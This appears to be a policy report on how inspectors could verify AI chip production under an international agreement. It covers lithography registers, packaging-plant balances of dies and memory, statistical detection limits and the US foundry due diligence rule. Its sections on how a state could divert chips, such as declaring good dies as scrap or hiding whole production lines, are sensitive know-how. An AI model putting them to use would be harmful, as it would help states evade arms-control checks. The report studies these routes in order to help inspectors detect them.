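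Memory makers have so few EUV layers to replace that they can manage without EUV more easily than logic fabs can. Micron made the DRAM for its HBM3E entirely with DUV and adopted EUV only for its next generation, in 2025. CXMT also works without EUV, but Micron's success suggests that the lack of EUV need not be the main cause of CXMT's poor yields. An EUV register would therefore miss some of the world's HBM as well as SMIC's processor dies.

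### What it would take to add immersion machines

Tracking EUV machines alone would miss some routes to making AI chips, but adding immersion machines would cover most of the rest. Chipmakers use immersion machines for many layers even in fabs that have EUV, so a register of them would cover TSMC's 3-nanometre lines as well as SMIC's 7-nanometre ones. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, already recommended that the United States and its allies restrict exports of both types of machine.

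A register that included immersion machines would be much larger than one limited to EUV machines. ASML has sold immersion machines since the mid-2000s and ships about twice as many of them as EUV machines. About 95 percent of all the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so well over a thousand immersion machines are probably running. Nikon also makes them in Japan, and Aishengna now makes them in China. As with bonders, inspectors would have to trace second-hand sales.

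ASML needs an export licence to ship immersion machines outside the European Union, so existing Dutch government records should show where recent ones went. But the government didn't control exports of all advanced DUV machines until September 2024. AEI points out that Chinese companies had about two years to stockpile equipment while governments tightened the rules in stages. States could stockpile too if negotiators announced long beforehand that an agreement would cover immersion machines.

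The bigger problem is that immersion machines have many legitimate uses, including phone processors, camera sensors, flash memory and car chips. An inspectorate could use aperture and alignment accuracy to decide which machines to register, as AEI proposes for export controls. It would still not know what they were printing, because the same machine can make 28-nanometre chips for cars one day and 7-nanometre AI dies the next.

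To detect multi-patterning, inspectors would need to see the masks and the record of each wafer's exposures. If a wafer returned to the lithography machine several times for the same layer, they could infer that the fab was using multi-patterning. But DRAM, flash and phone chips need multi-patterning too, so inspectors would also have to classify the chip's design. They would need the same access as for wafer monitoring, but in many more fabs, most of which have never made an AI chip. Limiting these inspections to fabs that can make 7-nanometre chips would reduce the burden, but states could then dispute which fabs qualify.

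ASML's service records could help inspectors check where these fabs' machines are, though export policy may end the servicing. McGuire says that ASML probably keeps SMIC's DUV machines running, and that allied firms still have staff at advanced Chinese fabs. CNAS thinks that cutting off maintenance would significantly degrade China's machines within a year. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban such servicing for SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing by turning to independent engineers and grey-market parts. If that works, the machines would keep running without ASML, and inspectors would lose its service records.

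## What can packaging checks catch that wafer counts miss?

An accelerator with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks uses four stacks per die, whatever the fab's yield. The packaging plant handles both parts, so inspectors there can check one count against the other. A wafer count may miss dies that a fab made but didn't report, but someone still has to supply four HBM stacks for each one.

### Balancing dies against memory

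Epoch AI already makes a rough comparison of this kind from public data. It starts with the number of accelerators and works backwards to the parts they used:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

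The first term in the first bracket is the number of candidate dies on a wafer divided by the number each accelerator needs. Packaging yield appears in every formula because failed packages use up parts too. For HBM, inspectors could count stacks and leave out the price.

Suppose a plant ships 490,000 accelerators in a year, each with two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and its packaging yield is 98 percent. The plant must have started 500,000 packages, using a million dies and four million stacks. If each interposer wafer supplies ten packages, it also used 50,000 interposer wafers. If the fab gets 60 candidate dies from each logic wafer and 70 percent of them work, the million dies took about 23,800 logic wafers.

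That last figure, the number of wafers the fab must have made, is the least certain. Epoch AI's range of die yields, 50 to 85 percent, gives anywhere from 19,600 to 33,300 wafers. Packaging yields for the mature form of CoWoS range only from 95 to 99 percent, so the number of interposer wafers varies only between 49,500 and 51,600. Inspectors can therefore work out what went into the packages much more precisely than how many wafers the fab must have made.

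The plant's account for the year might look like this:

| | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Interposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,010,000 | 4,108,000 | 506,000 |
| In shipped packages | 980,000 | 3,920,000 | 490,000 |
| In failed packages | 20,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Increase in stock | 10,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 48,000 | 6,000 |

The recorded dies are all accounted for, but 48,000 memory stacks and 6,000 interposers are missing, which are the quantities needed for 6,000 accelerators. Theft could explain the missing memory, but a thief would have little use for bare interposers. More likely, the plant used them to package 12,000 dies that it never recorded. Those dies would fill fewer than 300 logic wafers, which a fab could easily hide among its phone-chip wafers.

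Epoch AI's public version of this comparison can't do as much. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking its own chip-sales estimates among the purposes of the data, but the formulas for logic, packaging and memory all use the same chip counts. If those counts are 10 percent too high, all three estimates will be 10 percent too high and will still agree with one another. Testing the counts requires comparing each estimate with the supply of that part, which Epoch AI calculates separately.

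Packaging supply is a much stricter check on estimates of chip production than logic wafer supply. In the first quarter of 2025, the four American designers used an estimated 99 percent of CoWoS supply. If they had made 10 percent more chips than Epoch AI estimated, they would have needed more CoWoS than existed. The same extra chips would have raised their share of advanced logic wafers by only about one percentage point, which would not have looked suspicious. Epoch AI warns that its estimate for that quarter is fragile, because many of its simulations already put demand above supply. Over the whole of 2025, demand exceeded supply in almost none of the simulations for CoWoS and in about 5 percent of those for HBM.

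### How small a diversion could inspectors detect?

No account balances perfectly, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. Suppose the errors follow the usual bell curve. If inspectors will accept false alarms at 5 percent of honest plants, they should set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors. To catch a diversion 95 percent of the time, the diversion has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors:

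smallest reliably detectable diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error.

A 2 percent standard error on one million dies is 20,000 dies, which sets the alarm threshold at a gap of about 33,000 dies. A state could divert up to about 66,000 dies, enough for 33,000 accelerators, before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing.

| Dies diverted | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
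| 0 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 33,000 | 50% |
| 66,000 | 95% |

A state that diverted 10,000 dies would therefore get away with it seven times out of eight, and would have 5,000 accelerators.

In the plant's account above, the missing stacks are about 1.2 percent of those received. Inspectors could detect this gap reliably only if the standard error were below 0.36 percent. A packaging plant should be able to achieve that, because HBM stacks arrive as tested parts that staff can count one by one. The errors come from deliveries in transit on the closing date, broken parts and sloppy records. An error of 2 percent is more typical of a fab, where the number of good dies depends on which rejects actually failed.

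A second count of the same dies helps if its errors are independent of the first. With two counts, each with a standard error of σ, the average has a standard error of

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the detection limit falls from 66,000 dies to 47,000. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 57,000. If both counts rest on the same wrong yield or the same forged batch list, ρ is 1 and the second count adds nothing.

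To compare what a fab shipped with what a packaging plant received, inspectors subtract one count from the other, so the gap contains the errors of both. If the fab's count has an error of 2 percent and the packaging plant's has an error of 0.3 percent, the gap has an error of √(2² + 0.3²), or 2.02 percent. A precise packaging count is therefore very useful for counting the chips a plant made, but it does little to reveal dies that disappeared on the way there. If the packaging plant simply copies the fab's figures, the gap will always be zero, which inspectors could mistake for accurate records.

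Inspectors could avoid much of this arithmetic by matching individual dies to the fab's declaration. Many processors carry an electronic ID that records which wafer they came from and their position on it. A packaged die that is missing from the declaration is suspicious even if the totals agree. A dishonest fab could copy a declared die's ID onto an undeclared one, but inspectors would notice the duplicate if both dies passed through a monitored line.

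### Four ways to divert chips

How much packaging checks add depends on where the state breaks the rules.

| Diversion | Do the declared accounts balance? | Record most likely to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared wafers, packaged on a declared line | Not unless the plant also hides the memory and interposers | Identity numbers of dies; use of HBM and interposers |
| Good dies declared as scrap, packaged elsewhere | Yes | Counts and retests of the fab's stored rejects |
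| Wholly separate production | Yes | None in the accounts; tool deliveries and servicing |
| Dies or HBM stockpiled before the agreement | Yes, if packaged elsewhere | Opening inventory, compared with past production |

Packaging checks are most useful for catching undeclared wafers that are packaged on a declared line. If the plant's staff record the extra dies, the dies' identity numbers won't match the fab's declaration. If they leave the dies out, they also have to hide the memory and interposers used and the hours the machines ran.

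They would have to hide the packages too. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. If the plant in the example spread its 6,000 undeclared accelerators over the year, about 920 would be in process at any time, among 77,000 declared ones. Inspectors who arrived unannounced and checked 250 packages at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared accelerator. That assumes all the work happens on one site and staff have no time to move the packages to another room.

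A fab can divert good dies by declaring them as scrap. Suppose it makes 10,000 wafers with 60 candidate dies each. Its true yield is 70 percent, but it reports 65 percent and sends the difference, 30,000 good dies, to a secret packaging line. Its account shows 390,000 good dies and 210,000 rejects, which add up to the original 600,000. The declared packaging plant receives and packages 390,000 dies. Both accounts balance because they use the same false number, so no check at the declared plant, however careful, would uncover the diversion.

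Inspectors would have to recheck the fab's stored rejects. If the fab has sent 30,000 of them away, the store will be short, unless staff have replaced them with broken dies from elsewhere. The 15,000 accelerators also need 120,000 HBM stacks. That is only about 0.1 percent of a year's world output, too little to notice in the totals, but inspectors could find the stacks by tracing each delivery from the memory maker to a declared packaging plant.

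If a state has its own secret fab, memory supply and packaging line, none of the parts enter or leave a declared plant. The declared accounts would balance equally well with or without the secret programme, so a good balance is no evidence that the programme doesn't exist. Inspectors would have to search for the hidden plants instead.

Complete separation is hard, though. Huawei's accelerators have used dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and a covert programme that used either would leave a trace in the supplier's records. Inspectors would still need access to those records, which might be in a different country.

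Accounts start on the day the agreement takes effect, so they include parts stockpiled earlier only if the owner declares them as opening stock. If a declared plant later packages hidden dies, it will ship more than it recorded receiving, so inspectors should treat a surplus as seriously as a shortage. If an undeclared plant packages them, the declared accounts will still balance.

The amounts that companies buy before controls take effect can be very large, as with the HBM that Chinese companies bought before the American controls of December 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that the time it takes to write new controls can warn companies that they are coming, and that temporary licences can keep sales going afterwards. It also notes that China's antitrust conditions from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's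 supply of its processors. Negotiating an international agreement would probably take longer than writing an American rule and give everyone more warning.

Company accounts are a poor guide to stocks of memory and unfinished chips. To estimate Nvidia's HBM stock, Epoch AI had to assume that 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's raw materials were for data-centre processors and that HBM made up 30 to 70 percent of that share. Applied to a raw-materials balance of $3.8 billion, these assumptions give a range of $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM. Google's and Amazon's balance sheets don't include their unfinished chips, because outside partners handle the manufacturing.

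Inspectors could instead estimate hidden stockpiles by adding up past production and subtracting the parts in known chips. But if their estimate for one year's output of 100 million stacks had a standard error of 2 percent, they could reliably detect a hidden stockpile only if it held at least about 6.6 million stacks, enough for more than 800,000 accelerators. Searching for stockpiles and counting them when the agreement begins, and making it a violation in itself to hide them, would work much better.

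### What spare bonder capacity reveals

Inspectors can calculate the maximum number of undeclared packages a plant could have made on its registered bonders by subtracting its declared output from those machines' capacity.

A small amount of spare packaging capacity is reassuring because it leaves little room for undeclared chips. In the first quarter of 2025, CoWoS capacity was about 130,000 wafers on the straight-line figures that Epoch AI uses. The four designers used 99 percent of it, which left room for perhaps 13,000 other packages, at ten a wafer. In the second quarter, capacity was about 150,000 wafers and the four used 83 percent, which left room for some 260,000. Other customers took part of that room, so most of it was no sign of cheating, but inspectors would have had much more to check than in the first quarter.

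Totals can also be misleading when a plant runs several processes. Epoch AI mentions reports that stocks of CoWoS-S were building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply. A plant may therefore have many idle machines but be unable to package more Blackwell chips.

Machine logs show whether a plant used its spare capacity. Suppose a plant has enough bonders for 600,000 packages a year and declares 500,000, but the logs record enough working hours for 550,000. Inspectors would want the plant to explain the extra hours, which are enough for 50,000 more packages. Repairs, trial runs and reworked packages might account for them. The plant could also have raised its capacity without buying equipment, since shortening each bonding cycle by 10 percent would raise the maximum from 600,000 to about 667,000. Inspectors would therefore need to time the machines periodically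 and keep the logs out of the plant's control.

Spare packaging capacity also determines how quickly a state could turn a stockpile of dies into accelerators. A state with two million hidden dies and enough HBM could make a million accelerators. That would take ten years on a line with room for 100,000 extra packages a year. If the state had idle lines for a million, it could finish in one year, and inspectors might have only months to react. An agreement could reasonably limit idle packaging capacity for this reason, even at plants with perfect records.

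None of this helps with bonders that inspectors don't know about. If a declared plant has 20 bonders on the register and 12 on the floor, inspectors should ask where the other eight went. They can't detect a missing machine from packaging records or an undeclared shift from a register.

### The American rule that relies on packagers

Since January 2025 the United States has used packaging companies to check what a logic die is, though not to count dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a foundry (a fab that makes chips for other firms) may not know what its dies will become if someone else packages them. A customer could order a die with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then have a packager build it into a product above the legal performance limit. The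 design file may not help, because contracts can forbid the foundry from analysing it and performance is hard to judge from it.

The agency, which is part of the Commerce Department, therefore chose two facts that are easier to verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager can report how many transistors the finished package contains. Under the foundry due diligence rule, the agency presumes that any logic chip from a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a restricted AI chip, which needs an export licence. The original rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

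- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or has "authorized" status. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country and no parent company in China. The foundry must report to the agency every quarter how many restricted chips it sold them.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
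- One of 24 approved packagers, including ASE, Amkor and Intel, attests that the count is below the limit.

The foundry due diligence rule sets a limit of 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year of export and whether the chip contains HBM, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Before the rule, the warning sign for foundries was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

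A packager is well placed to make this check because it sees how many dies go into each package. But the limit applies to each package separately, so it does not stop anyone from making weaker chips in large numbers. Nvidia's V100, with about 21 billion transistors, would pass, though eight of them can match an H100. An inspectorate that used this method would also have to count packages.

#### Present status

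The rule's legal status became uncertain soon after it took effect. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide limits on AI chip exports, and some of the foundry rule seemed to depend on it. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the agency that it was unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies through exports of this kind. Moolenaar said many companies already seemed to follow the stricter reading, so the gap may have been smaller in practice than the rule's wording allowed.

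Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly because the agency needed longer to process applications. Designers that apply in time can keep their status for 180 days afterwards. Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export controls, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries.

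The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept a narrower version of the foundry rule. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, reports that neither the foundry's own check nor a packager's attestation is enough any more for designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with a parent company there. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Packagers can still attest for designers elsewhere.

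The United States has stopped relying on packagers for the customers it trusts least. ETNews says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs into chips that stay under the transistor limit. A packager can report each of those chips accurately without knowing that they are parts of one design.

Some evidence also suggests that the earlier checks let AI chips through. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how those orders worked, and the chips may have been legal because they were below the limit. TSMC has suspended the affected orders and now generally limits these designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips that need neither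 HBM nor advanced packaging. It also wants closer checks on each customer's owners, shipping routes and packaging companies.

#### Criticisms

The most common complaint is that the rule covers too much. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and that the latest change threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. CSIS had made a similar point about the original version, under which an exporter could lose the sale of a harmless chip because nobody on the approved lists would vouch for it. An inspectorate would face the same trade-off, since raising the transistor limit or covering only finer processes would spare more phone chips but miss more AI chips.

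CSIS also argued that foundries do most of the work, because they have to collect and verify information about both designers and packagers. One author used to be a lawyer at TSMC, the company with the most to lose, but the description matches the rule. CSIS doubted that the agency had the staff and technology to enforce the rule. Most of its examples concerned the Diffusion Rule's export quotas, which no longer apply, but the foundry rule still depends heavily on companies' self-reporting.

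A packager's location can matter as much as its name. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders for packaging in China even when the packager was on the approved list. The list excludes every Chinese company because the agency thinks they could be pressured to give false information. This precaution makes sense for an export control, but China would probably not accept it in a treaty. Under an agreement between rivals, inspectors would have to do the count themselves or leave it to someone both sides trust.

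### Cost and confidentiality

Attestations take little time. The agency expected its 2026 extension to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours per designer. A material balance is more expensive because it needs cameras or readers that record every die and stack, sealed machine logs, secure storage for failed packages, and inspectors who can arrive without notice. But it is manageable at a plant that starts 500,000 packages a year, since only 10,000 of them fail, whereas the fab in the scrap example has to store 210,000 rejects from just 10,000 wafers. The total cost rises with each company that opens a packaging line. If only one plant in a country stays outside the system, its dies and memory will show up as a gap in everyone else's accounts.

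Packaging inspectors can count dies, memory stacks and interposers without seeing a layout, so the more sensitive information they would handle is commercial. From a plant's accounts, they could learn how many chips each customer is making and how much memory it has in stock, months before the customer announces any results. Investors and competitors would pay well for those figures.

The fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant could send encrypted lists of part numbers to a neutral body, whose computers would report only the mismatches. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral authorities of this kind, and would apply the strictest checks to the chips where a failure would do the most harm. On a mixed packaging line, inspectors could follow every accelerator and take only occasional samples of server CPUs. They would still have to open some packages labelled as CPUs, because a state could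 otherwise avoid the stricter checks by mislabelling accelerators.
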